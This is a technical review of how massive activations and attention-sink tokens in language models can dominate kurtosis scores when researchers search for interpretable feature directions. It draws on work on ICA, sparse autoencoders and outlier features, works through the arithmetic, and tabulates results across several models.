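# Massive activations and attention sinks as confounds in kurtosis-based feature search

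## Kurtosis, feature directions and the outliers that disturb them

Researchers use kurtosis-based feature search to look for meaningful directions inside a language model. They run the model on a large body of text, record its internal activation vectors, and look for directions along which a few vectors lie far from the rest. Kurtosis, a statistic based on fourth powers, measures how heavy the tails are along each direction. But at a handful of positions, mostly the first one in a text and some punctuation marks, the vectors contain numbers thousands of times larger than usual, and these few positions can determine which directions have the highest kurtosis.

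### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and keeps a running vector for each one. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream and each of its coordinates a channel. Pythia-70M, a small model common in interpretability work, has 512 channels, and LLaMA2-7B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 4,096.

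The architecture does not give individual channels a meaning. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices that could compensate for any change of coordinates. If we rotate the stream and change the matrices to match, the model computes the same function, apart from a small effect of its normalisation layers. Researchers therefore look at directions, which are unit vectors $v$ in activation space. The projection of a token's activation $h$ on $v$ is the inner product $\langle v, h\rangle$, one number per token. A channel is the special case in which $v$ has a single non-zero entry.

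The search rests on the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) write each activation as a weighted sum of unknown feature vectors and assume that most of the weights are zero on any one token. A model can have more features than channels, which is called superposition, because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere with each other. The features they recovered include directions that respond to apostrophes, the word "the" and line breaks. Calling a direction a feature means claiming that the projection onto it tracks something a person could name.

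### Excess kurtosis

For a direction $v$ and $n$ tokens with projections $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and mean $\bar z$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2\right)^2} - 3 .$$

The numerator is the fourth central moment, and the denominator is the squared variance. Doubling every projection leaves the kurtosis unchanged because the factor cancels. Subtracting 3 gives every Gaussian a score of zero. Heavy-tailed distributions have positive scores, and flat, box-like ones have negative scores. Some definitions omit the subtraction, so a Gaussian scores 3.

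Adding a single 20 to the made-up sample −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 shows how much one value can change kurtosis.

| Sample | Variance | Fourth central moment | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten numbers | 1.2 | 3.6 | −0.5 |
| The ten numbers and one 20 | 34.1 | 9,970 | 5.5 |
| The ten numbers repeated 100 times, and one 20 | 1.6 | 163 | 60.8 |

Only the last row resembles real data. One of its 1,001 values is extreme, and that value contributes a quarter of the variance but 98 per cent of the fourth moment. A bigger sample doesn't protect the score, because the other thousand values keep the variance small, and the score rises to about 61.

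### Why a feature should have heavy tails

If a feature takes the value 1 on a share $q$ of all tokens and 0 on the rest, its excess kurtosis is $1/(q(1-q)) - 6$. This is about 95 when $q = 0.01$, 0.25 when $q = 0.2$, and −2, the lowest possible value, when $q = 0.5$. Heavy tails therefore indicate rarity, and a search for them will miss a good feature that is active on a fifth of the tokens.

A direction picked at random behaves differently, because it catches a little of many features at once. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, give the rule that makes this exact for kurtosis: the kurtosis of independent sources adds up, and each source counts with the fourth power of its weight (their kurtosis is the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance, which equals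 $\kappa$ when the variance is 1). For sources of unit variance with excess kurtoses $\kappa_j$, and weights $w_j$ whose squares sum to 1, the mixture therefore has

$$\kappa = \sum_j w_j^4\, \kappa_j .$$

An equal mix of a hundred features that each score 95, with weights of 0.1, scores only 0.95. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that, in general, the score reaches its maximum only where a single weight is non-zero, meaning the direction isolates one source.

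Cunningham and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They reason that the interference from all the other active features should be roughly Gaussian, so a direction that reads one feature will stand out by its heavier tails. They also find a weak correlation between kurtosis and interpretability. The theorem gives a good reason to look for such directions, but it does not quite cover this case. It assumes independent sources, and features in text are surely correlated. The basic version of the theory also assumes no more sources than channels, but under superposition the features outnumber the channels.

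One direction in *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) scores about −22 on the word "after" in two different sentences, and near zero when "when" or "through" replaces it (the sign is arbitrary). Its excess kurtosis across tokens is 298, compared with 31 for a direction for talk about video games, which depends on more of the surrounding text.

### Ranking, projection pursuit and ICA

The search that takes the least compute starts from existing directions and sorts them by $\kappa$. The candidates may be the channels, the neurons of a layer, or the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Liu and Han compared families of directions on a million token positions in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In every layer they also scored 32,768 random directions, which have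 no special meaning, as a null baseline. Activations along the random directions were close to Gaussian. The decoder vectors of public SAEs scored higher, although nobody trains an SAE for kurtosis, and the directions from independent component analysis scored highest. Before scoring, Liu and Han divided each activation vector by its own length, which reduces tokens with huge vectors to the same size as the others. We can therefore infer little from their baseline about what random directions would score on raw activations.

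Projection pursuit searches the whole space instead of a list of candidates. *A survey of dimensionality reduction techniques* (2014) describes it as an exploratory method that looks for the projections of maximum kurtosis, and notes that kurtosis can be very sensitive to outliers. Miettinen, Taskinen and colleagues mention in *Fourth Moments and ICA* that statisticians also use the fourth moment to find clusters. This is a problem for feature search because a small group of tokens far from all the others is a cluster, and a search for high kurtosis can be expected to find it.

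Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a whole set of directions at once. Hyvärinen and Oja introduce it with the example of two people speaking at once in a room where two microphones record different mixtures of their voices. ICA recovers the separate voices from the mixtures alone. It first centres the data, then whitens them with a linear map that removes all correlations and gives every direction unit variance. Only a rotation is then left to choose, and ICA picks the one that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. If the data are purely Gaussian, this criterion can't favour any rotation, because whitened Gaussian data look the same from every angle.

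Kurtosis is one possible measure for that last step. *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (2010) defends it on the grounds that it takes little computation, is mathematically tractable, and has no false peaks when the data are unlimited and fit the model without noise. The paper acknowledges that others object to its sensitivity to outliers. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, ICA needs only non-Gaussian sources and can work without fourth moments. Liu and Han fitted their directions with the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which grows only linearly for large values, and used kurtosis only afterwards to describe what they had found.

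### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and plotted the size of every value in a middle layer. Each hidden state, which here means the vectors of all tokens in the sentence at that layer, held about 40,000 values with a median size of about 0.2. At most four were enormous, and the largest was about 2,000, ten thousand times the median. These values appeared in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues loosely define a massive activation as a value whose size is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In one hidden state of this model, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the fifth was 157 and the tenth was 46. The top one per cent of values began at 1.1.

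The same tokens tend to draw attention, the mechanism through which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52 per cent of all attention in GPT2-Medium goes to the first token, which rarely carries much information. A token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning is called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations have appeared in LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on exactly the tokens that carry them. But the link may be looser than this suggests, because large outliers remained in the residual stream when Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula so that the first token no longer dominated.

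Here, a "sink token" is any token that carries massive activations, whether or not it also draws attention, because a kurtosis score depends only on the large values. All other tokens are ordinary tokens. The same few channels hold nearly constant values at every sink token, so the vectors of these tokens all point in roughly the same direction, which we call the sink direction.

In a kurtosis search, sink tokens look almost exactly like a sparse feature because they are rare and their projections lie far from the rest and hardly vary. With the sizes measured in LLaMA2-7B, one massive activation adds as much to a sum of fourth powers as $10^{16}$ values of median size, more than any sample contains. A direction doesn't have to run along an affected channel to be disturbed. A random unit vector in 4,096 channels has entries of about 1/64, so a value of 2,000 still contributes about 31 to a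 random projection, where ordinary tokens give a few tenths. Both figures are calculated from the measured sizes. A high score on raw activations may therefore reflect only the sink tokens, and they raise the random baseline along with the candidates' scores. Liu and Han list tokens with very long vectors among the reasons standard ICA works badly on language models. No published study seems to have ranked the same directions with and without the sink tokens, so the size of the effect has to be estimated by calculation.

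### Massive activations and outlier features

Researchers knew that large values caused problems in language models before anyone described massive activations. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that large models stop working when their numbers are stored in 8 bits because a few channels have large values at many tokens. They call a channel an outlier feature if it has values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25 per cent of layers and at least 6 per cent of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels and affecting about 75 per cent of positions.

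A massive activation, by contrast, is a single number at a single token. Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in the same channels as outlier features. They applied Dettmers and colleagues' definition of an outlier feature to 100 sequences, required a channel to meet it on more than 90 of them, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these channels had massive activations. That result covers two sizes of one model family and may not hold for other models. Kaul and colleagues describe channels in GPT2-Medium whose activations are unusually large at all positions and most extreme at the first token, so the two phenomena seem to overlap in that model.

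The difference strongly affects a score taken across tokens. Dettmers and colleagues report that the outliers in a channel almost always share one sign, and subtracting the mean removes any shift common to all tokens. The formula for a sparse feature gives a rough estimate of what remains if a channel is treated as having just two values, one large and one small. If the large value occurs at 75 per cent of tokens, the excess kurtosis is −0.7. At 6 per cent, the lower limit in the definition, it is about 12, and at one token in a thousand it is 995. These figures are calculated for an idealised channel, but they suggest that outlier features can disturb a ranking somewhat and that massive activations can dominate it.

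### Two quantities called kurtosis

Much of the literature on outliers reports kurtosis across channels rather than across projections on a direction. Kaul and colleagues fix one token and one layer and compute kurtosis over the channels of that single vector, without subtracting 3. Elhage and colleagues average the same quantity over many tokens. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first take the root mean square of each channel over all tokens, then compute the kurtosis of these values across channels. The terminology does little to distinguish the two uses. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an "excess kurtosis" of over 100 for a small model trained with Adam, also as evidence of outlier channels.

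| Used by | The sum runs over | Value without outliers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | tokens, for one direction | 0 (Gaussian) | about the number of tokens |
| Kaul and colleagues | channels, for one token | 3 (Gaussian) | about the number of channels |
| He and colleagues | channels, after averaging over tokens | 1 (all channels equal) | the number of channels |

When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to real activations, the kurtosis over channels fell to almost exactly 3, although a rotation destroys no information. High kurtosis over channels therefore shows that large values line up with the coordinate axes, but it doesn't show whether any direction represents a concept. A sparse feature written along a random direction spreads thinly over all the channels and can leave their kurtosis near 3, even if the feature's own kurtosis across tokens is in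 the hundreds. Conversely, a channel with a value near 60 at every token produces very high kurtosis over channels but no heavy tail across tokens.

The limits in the last column make comparisons between models risky. Kaul and colleagues show that, in a simplified vector with one dominant channel and Gaussian noise in the others, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of channels, so a wider model scores higher because of its width alone. He and colleagues' version also does not distinguish massive activations from outlier features. A channel with the value 2,000 at one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere has a root mean square of 63, the same as a channel that holds 63 throughout. Kaul and colleagues' version keeps the tokens separate and can show that the first channel is unusual.

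A high kurtosis across tokens, $\kappa(v)$, means that a few tokens lie far out along $v$, but its value does not depend on whether these are forty mentions of one chemical element or the first tokens of forty documents. To find out which they are, one has to look at the tokens that contribute most to the sum of fourth powers.

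## How far high kurtosis predicts an interpretable direction

Protecting a kurtosis search from sink tokens is only worthwhile if high scores help find directions that people can interpret. The evidence suggests that they do, to a limited extent. Among the directions that ICA finds, those that score near zero are mostly uninterpretable, but above a low threshold, a higher score does little to predict which direction has the clearer meaning.

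### Correlations with automated scores

An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper on SAEs contains an early test. To score each SAE feature's interpretability, they had GPT-4 read five 64-token text fragments on which the feature was strongly active and write an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A feature that GPT-4 described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

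Cunningham and colleagues then compared these scores with the moments of the features' activations, across all layers of the residual stream and five dictionary sizes. Their text gives a correlation of 0.19 for skew, which measures asymmetry, and 0.24 for kurtosis, but the accompanying table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Kurtosis is therefore the better predictor of interpretability in the text and skew is the better one in the table, though all four correlations are weak. Kurtosis accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in the scores using the text's figure, and about 2 per cent using the table's. It still did better than the variance of the activations, whose correlation was 0.02.

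Skew and kurtosis provide nearly the same evidence here. If a feature takes the value 1 on a small share of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its excess kurtosis equals its squared skew minus 2, so both statistics rank such features in the same order. SAE activations are similar because they are never negative and mostly zero.

The setup may have made the correlation look weaker or stronger than it is. All the features came from SAEs, which are trained to make features sparse, and a correlation usually shrinks when the sample lacks one end of the range. But each interpretability score was computed from only 640 tokens, half of them from fragments chosen for their high activations, so a few large values can determine the score. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture makes activations relatively easy to identify. With random fragments alone, the scores were much lower, although SAE features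 still scored higher than the alternatives.

Outliers may also have contributed. The scoring procedure doesn't remove first tokens, which make up one in 64 positions in such short fragments. When Cunningham and colleagues looked for the feature most active on an apostrophe, they found what they call an "outlier dimension feature".

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the interpretability of directions found by different methods, using 150 directions from each. Apart from SAEs, ICA did best, ahead of random directions, single channels and principal component analysis, which picks the directions of largest variance. By layer 4, ICA's directions were about as interpretable as the SAEs'. They attribute ICA's lead over the other baselines to its search for non-Gaussian directions. Single channels, where massive activations occur, were no more interpretable than random directions.

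### Random, SAE and ICA directions compared

Liu and Han's comparison covers far more directions. They used Pile-10k, a set of 10,000 documents from a large public collection, cut each document to 1,024 tokens, drew the million positions at random, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They ran ICA separately on each layer, then compared the median kurtosis of each family of directions. Random directions scored lowest and ICA directions highest, and they report the same order in all three models. The wording is more careful on the ICA Lens project's web page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, where ICA directions "typically exceed" those of the SAEs.

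ICA's lead in kurtosis mostly confirms that the fit worked, because ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. The SAEs' lead over random directions is more informative, because SAE training doesn't measure kurtosis. But sparse activity and heavy tails are closely related, so the opposite result would have been surprising.

Liu and Han distinguish a component's reading direction, whose projection gives the component's score, from its writing direction, along which the component adds to the activation. Their comparison also favours ICA because they measured ICA on its reading directions but SAEs on their decoder vectors, which are writing directions. A projection on a writing direction also picks up every other feature that isn't orthogonal to it, and mixing in other sources usually lowers kurtosis. The SAEs' reading directions might therefore have scored higher.

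### What annotators could label

To test whether the ICA components are interpretable, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model and had expert annotators label them. The annotators proposed a label based on each component's strongest examples, wrote sentences that should activate the component and matched sentences that should not, and revised the label until it fitted. They gave 127 of the 150 components a high-confidence label, 8 a medium-confidence one and 7 a low-confidence one, while 8 remained unclear. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences, found 121 supported and 6 partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8 out of 10.

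The audits show that people can make sense of most ICA components, but they don't establish that kurtosis is the reason, because nobody labelled random directions or principal components under the same protocol. The judgements also weren't blind, since the second expert knew the original labels and the annotators could see each component's kurtosis.

Liu and Han published the kurtosis of all 150 components next to the labels, which allows a more direct check. The counts below are calculated from that list.

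| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | Medium | Low or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 to 10 | 26 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 to 50 | 77 | 69 | 6 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 37 | 35 | 0 | 2 |

Nine of the ten components with kurtosis below 2 have a low-confidence label or none. These nearly Gaussian components may be left over because ICA has to return a full set of directions even after finding most of the non-Gaussian ones. Of the components above 2, 90 per cent have a high-confidence label. The share rises from 85 per cent for kurtosis between 2 and 10 to 95 per cent at 50 or more, but that is a difference of only a few labels and may be chance. Five of the 150 components come from the models' input embeddings, where ICA works on vocabulary entries instead of sampled positions.

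Liu and Han also tested whether the components are useful by training simple classifiers on a handful of them at a time, for example to separate world news from other news. ICA components consistently did better than principal components in all three models and about as well as public SAE features. Since principal components maximise variance, this supports non-Gaussianity over variance as a criterion.

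### High scores favour local patterns

Components differ in how much context they depend on, from a single word to several sentences. Liu and Han measure this with an "effective receptive field". For each component, they collect the strongest examples, usually about 20, that have the same sign as the strongest one and more than half its magnitude. They give the model only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. They stop when the component is again among the 15 strongest at the last token and has the same sign as before. The receptive field is the average number of tokens this takes.

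Kurtosis and receptive field have a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50, depending on the model, so components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context. Liu and Han suggest that this may explain the link between kurtosis and interpretability that Cunningham and colleagues found. When a single word triggers a component, that word appears in every top example, so people and language models can easily name it. Liu and Han claim only a correlation, not a cause. If they are right, the link partly reflects how easy a pattern is to spot, which makes it weaker evidence that a direction cleanly isolates a concept. A researcher looking for a topic or a genre would then have to search well below the top of a kurtosis ranking.

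Individual components from the audit show how loosely the score follows meaning.

| What the component responds to | Model and layer | Receptive field | Excess kurtosis | Confidence in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | GPT-2 Small, 0 | 1.0 | 298 | high |
| A memorised string in code | Qwen 3.5 2B Base, 23 | 11 or more | 184 | low |
| Apostrophes, pattern unknown | Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 11 or more | 75 | unclear |
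| Talk about video games | GPT-2 Small, 10 | 3.2 | 31 | high |
| References to a spokesperson | GPT-2 Small, 9 | 5.3 | 24 | high |
| Polynomials | Gemma 2 2B, 9 | 4.2 | 2.6 | high |
| Something changing at a stated time | Gemma 2 2B, 8 | 6 | 1.2 | high |

The annotators could not explain the apostrophe component, even though its kurtosis is almost thirty times that of the polynomial component. The second expert narrowed the polynomial component down to the minus sign in algebraic expressions. The memorised string is a warning about sink tokens because, if it recurs in the sample, it presumably produces a small group of nearly identical vectors, as sink tokens do.

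Massive activations may also affect the receptive field. When the model receives only the last token of an example, that token comes first in the input unless a start marker precedes it. Its vector may then resemble a sink token's, in which case the component would need more text for reasons unrelated to context. Liu and Han often find the largest receptive fields in the middle layers, where massive activations are also present. However, the effect can't be universal, because many components in those layers need only one token.

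### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Researchers can also compute kurtosis from a model's weights, without running the model on any text. A neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiply this vector by the matrix that turns the model's final state into predictions. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, measuring how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. They compute kurtosis over these numbers, so a neuron that promotes a few tokens and barely affects the rest scores high.

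Avrahamy and colleagues tested the idea by comparing neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis ranked at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. The top tenth of neurons in Llama-2-7B would therefore contain half of the concept neurons, five times as many as expected by chance. Even so, if one neuron in a hundred encoded a single concept (an assumed figure), 95 per cent of the neurons in the top tenth would be false positives. Avrahamy and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues and by Lad and colleagues on "universal" neurons, a small group with high vocabulary kurtosis, concentrated in the middle and late layers.

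ROTATE turns a neuron's weight vector towards directions with higher vocabulary kurtosis, with a penalty for moving far from the original vector. To check a direction, a language model writes 40 examples that match its description and 40 that do not, and the direction passes if the neuron responds significantly more strongly to the matching ones. Between 46 and 71 per cent of ROTATE's directions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49 per cent of SAE features and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline. FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, did no better than chance on the weights of Gemma 2. High kurtosis alone was apparently not enough, and the penalty that keeps each direction close to its neuron may account for much of ROTATE's success.

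First tokens can't distort these scores because the method uses no sampled text. But the vocabulary includes "glitch tokens", which the model hardly learned during training, and some of their embeddings have extreme lengths. Avrahamy and colleagues describe these tokens as degenerate attractors for the search and mask the known ones before starting it.

### First tokens in the ICA Lens results

Liu and Han sampled positions uniformly and do not mention masking sink tokens or leaving out first tokens. The ICA Lens model card for a later fit of GPT-2 Small lists about 5.5 million tokens in the shortened documents and records no exclusions. That fit used every token, but a random sample of one million would include about 1,800 first tokens, or 0.18 per cent. For Gemma 2 2B, according to its ICA Lens card, the software puts a beginning-of-text marker before each document and leaves the marker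 out of the sample. Neither card establishes how the fits for the paper treated these tokens, and removing the marker would not remove delimiters that carry massive activations.

Liu and Han give no kurtosis figures for raw activations or for a sample without sink tokens. Even after row normalisation, the sink tokens' vectors point in nearly the same direction, and ICA could produce a component for them in each layer. The published results would probably not reveal such a component. One extreme component hardly changes a median over hundreds, and if every layer of GPT-2 Small had one among its 768, an audit of 50 random components would have about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them.

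The audit included a GPT-2 Small component that responds to early positions in a document and has a kurtosis of 11. A component active only on first tokens would have a kurtosis of about 540 by the formula for a sparse feature, so this one must also respond to many other tokens.

It is therefore unknown whether the order of random, SAE and ICA directions would hold on raw activations, or how many of the top ICA directions rank highly because of sink tokens. Researchers could answer both questions by scoring the same directions on raw and row-normalised activations, each with and without the sink tokens, but they would need to know which positions carry massive activations. ICA Lens' *Future projects* lists the effect of normalisation on the geometry of activations as an open question.

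## Locating the massive activations in a model

To score directions with and without the sink tokens, a researcher first has to find those tokens. In most models examined so far, massive activations appear in an early layer, stay almost unchanged through the middle of the network and disappear near the end, so the researcher can plan part of the search in advance. The positions of these activations in the text vary from model to model, so the researcher has to measure them.

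### How a feed-forward block produces them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on models of the Llama and Qwen families. (Its first author is Shangwen Sun. "Sun and colleagues" here means the group led by Mingjie Sun that wrote the 2024 paper on massive activations.) Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks read a normalised copy of the residual stream, $\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, where $d$ is the number of channels.

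Before a certain early block, the vectors of future sink tokens are no larger than any others. In LLaMA2-7B the change comes in the feed-forward block of layer 2, which computes

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that returns large positive inputs almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for sink tokens, SiLU changes its input vector as a whole very little. If we leave SiLU out, each entry in the large brackets is the product of two linear functions of $\tilde h$, so the output in channel $k$ is a quadratic form, $\tilde h^\top S_k \tilde h$, where the symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights.

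In most channels, no eigenvalue of $S_k$ stands out. In the few affected channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same in all of them. The output there is approximately

$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and $s$. The block therefore acts as an amplifier for one input direction. With 4,096 channels, $d\cos^2\theta$ averages 1 for a vector that points in a random direction and reaches 4,096 for one that points exactly along $s$.

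This formula explains most of what a researcher will see. Only a few channels have massive activations because only a few have a large $\lambda_k$. These channels rise together because they all respond to the same direction $s$. The ratio between any two of them, $k$ and $l$, stays fixed at $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ because the shared factor $d\cos^2\theta$ cancels. Only a few tokens are affected because few vectors come close to $s$.

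The values that Sun and colleagues recorded two years earlier fit this well. Over 100 sequences, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each deviation is 5.5 per cent of the size of its mean, as expected if both values are fixed multiples of one fluctuating quantity. In the hidden state whose largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, the ratio of the first two is 1.69 and that of the next two is 1.68. Both pairs presumably come from the same two channels, the first pair at the opening token and the second at a delimiter.

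*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that the gated feed-forward block is an efficient amplifier but not a necessary one. In models trained from scratch, the largest activation was 3,818 with the gated block and 3,369 with a standard two-layer block. It still reached 688 with a single linear layer and 637 in a model made only of attention blocks, but in those two designs the values built up over several layers. Researchers can therefore expect a sudden jump in Llama and Qwen models but may see a slow climb in others.

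In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm the sudden jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, but they attribute more of it to the normalisation step. In that layer, the step's learned per-channel scaling factors enlarge the first token's vector far more than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward weights then amplify it again. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold these factors into the weight matrices, so the two descriptions are compatible.

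### Why the first token and delimiters

A token becomes a sink token if the earlier blocks turn its vector towards $s$. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weights are always 1, whatever the text. The attention block therefore applies a fixed linear map to the first token, and training can shape that map to point the result towards $s$.

If this is right, almost any token should become a sink token when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by placing every vocabulary item at the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items produced massive activations there, and the share was at least 98.4 per cent in all seven models tested. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Items that produced massive activations at the first position rarely did so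 at later positions.

If a researcher cuts long documents into pieces and runs each piece separately, every piece has its own first token, even if the piece starts mid-sentence. The share $p$ of sink tokens then depends on the length of the pieces. With one sink token per piece, $p$ is about 1.6 per cent for pieces of 64 tokens and 0.02 per cent for pieces of 4,096.

Full stops and line breaks reach the same state by behaving like the first token. Their embeddings happen to align with the learned scaling factors of the early normalisation steps, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large. In many attention heads, each of these delimiters then attends mostly to itself. This leaves it almost as isolated as a first token, and the same fixed map turns it towards $s$. This explanation is probably incomplete, because it seems to apply to every full stop, whereas in LLaMA2-7B only the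 first full stop or line break carries massive activations.

Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations form at these positions during training because the first token is visible to every later token, and delimiters carry little meaning that the large values could overwrite.

### From the early layers to the last

A large value stays in the residual stream until a later block removes it. The middle blocks typically add values to the affected channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

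The layer numbers below are calculated from the block numbers that Sun, Canziani and colleagues report.

| Model | Number of layers | Values appear in layer | Values disappear in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

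A kurtosis search in almost any layer of these models will therefore encounter massive activations. They are absent from six early layers in Qwen3 8B, but from only one in LLaMA2-7B.

Not every model has this plateau. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest values keep growing across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models, which normalise both the input and the output of each block. In Falcon-2-11B the values rise in several steps, and in Gemma 7B they peak in the last layer. In such models, measuring the size at one middle layer does not give the size at another.

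### How the values attract attention

In an attention block, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token's normalised vector. A token gives more weight to an earlier token if its query has a large inner product with that token's key, and the head returns the weighted sum of the value vectors.

Normalisation scales a sink token's vector down to a length of 64, the square root of 4,096. If the vector's two large entries are 2,622 and 1,547, its original length is about 3,044, so those entries become about 55 and 33, and a typical entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Almost nothing remains of the token's own content, and the ratio of the large entries is fixed, so all sink tokens end up with nearly the same normalised vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between the sink tokens of LLaMA2-7B after the amplifying block, whereas the vectors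 had varied before it.

The keys computed from these vectors are also nearly constant, and they usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's space. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so these heads send most of their attention to the sink token in any text. Sun and colleagues saw this effect in the scores used to compute attention weights, where many scores between ordinary tokens were negative and scores towards sink tokens were slightly positive.

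A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something. If it attends to a sink token, it adds nearly the same vector at every position, whatever the text, and in that sense does very little. Sun and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution from the rest of the attention output in LLaMA2-7B and found it almost identical across later tokens and similar across inputs. Training experiments also support this explanation. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that could reduce its output depending on the current token, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 6.4 per cent and perplexity did not change.

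### What happens when the values are changed

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model uses the massive activations by overwriting them once, in the layer where they first appear, and then running the remaining layers. They measured perplexity (lower means better text prediction) on WikiText and two other text collections, and accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations to zero raised the WikiText perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut the average accuracy from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other sequences left perplexity at 5.47 and changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. LLaMA2-13B behaved similarly, with a perplexity of 4.88 before the change, 5,729 with zeros and 4.88 with averages. The model depends on these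 values, but they act as constants and contain no information about the particular text.

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 models and found massive activations in 17 of them when the input began with a beginning-of-sequence token (the "start marker"), which marks the start of a text in many models. The perplexities below are for WikiText with the start marker included.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
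|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the massive activations with their average values does almost no harm in any of these models, which supports the claim that the values are nearly constant. The claim that models depend on them is much weaker, because several models also run well without them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell these models from the ones that need the activations, only a weak tendency for removing them to do more harm in models where their size rises sharply, stays flat and then falls sharply across the layers.

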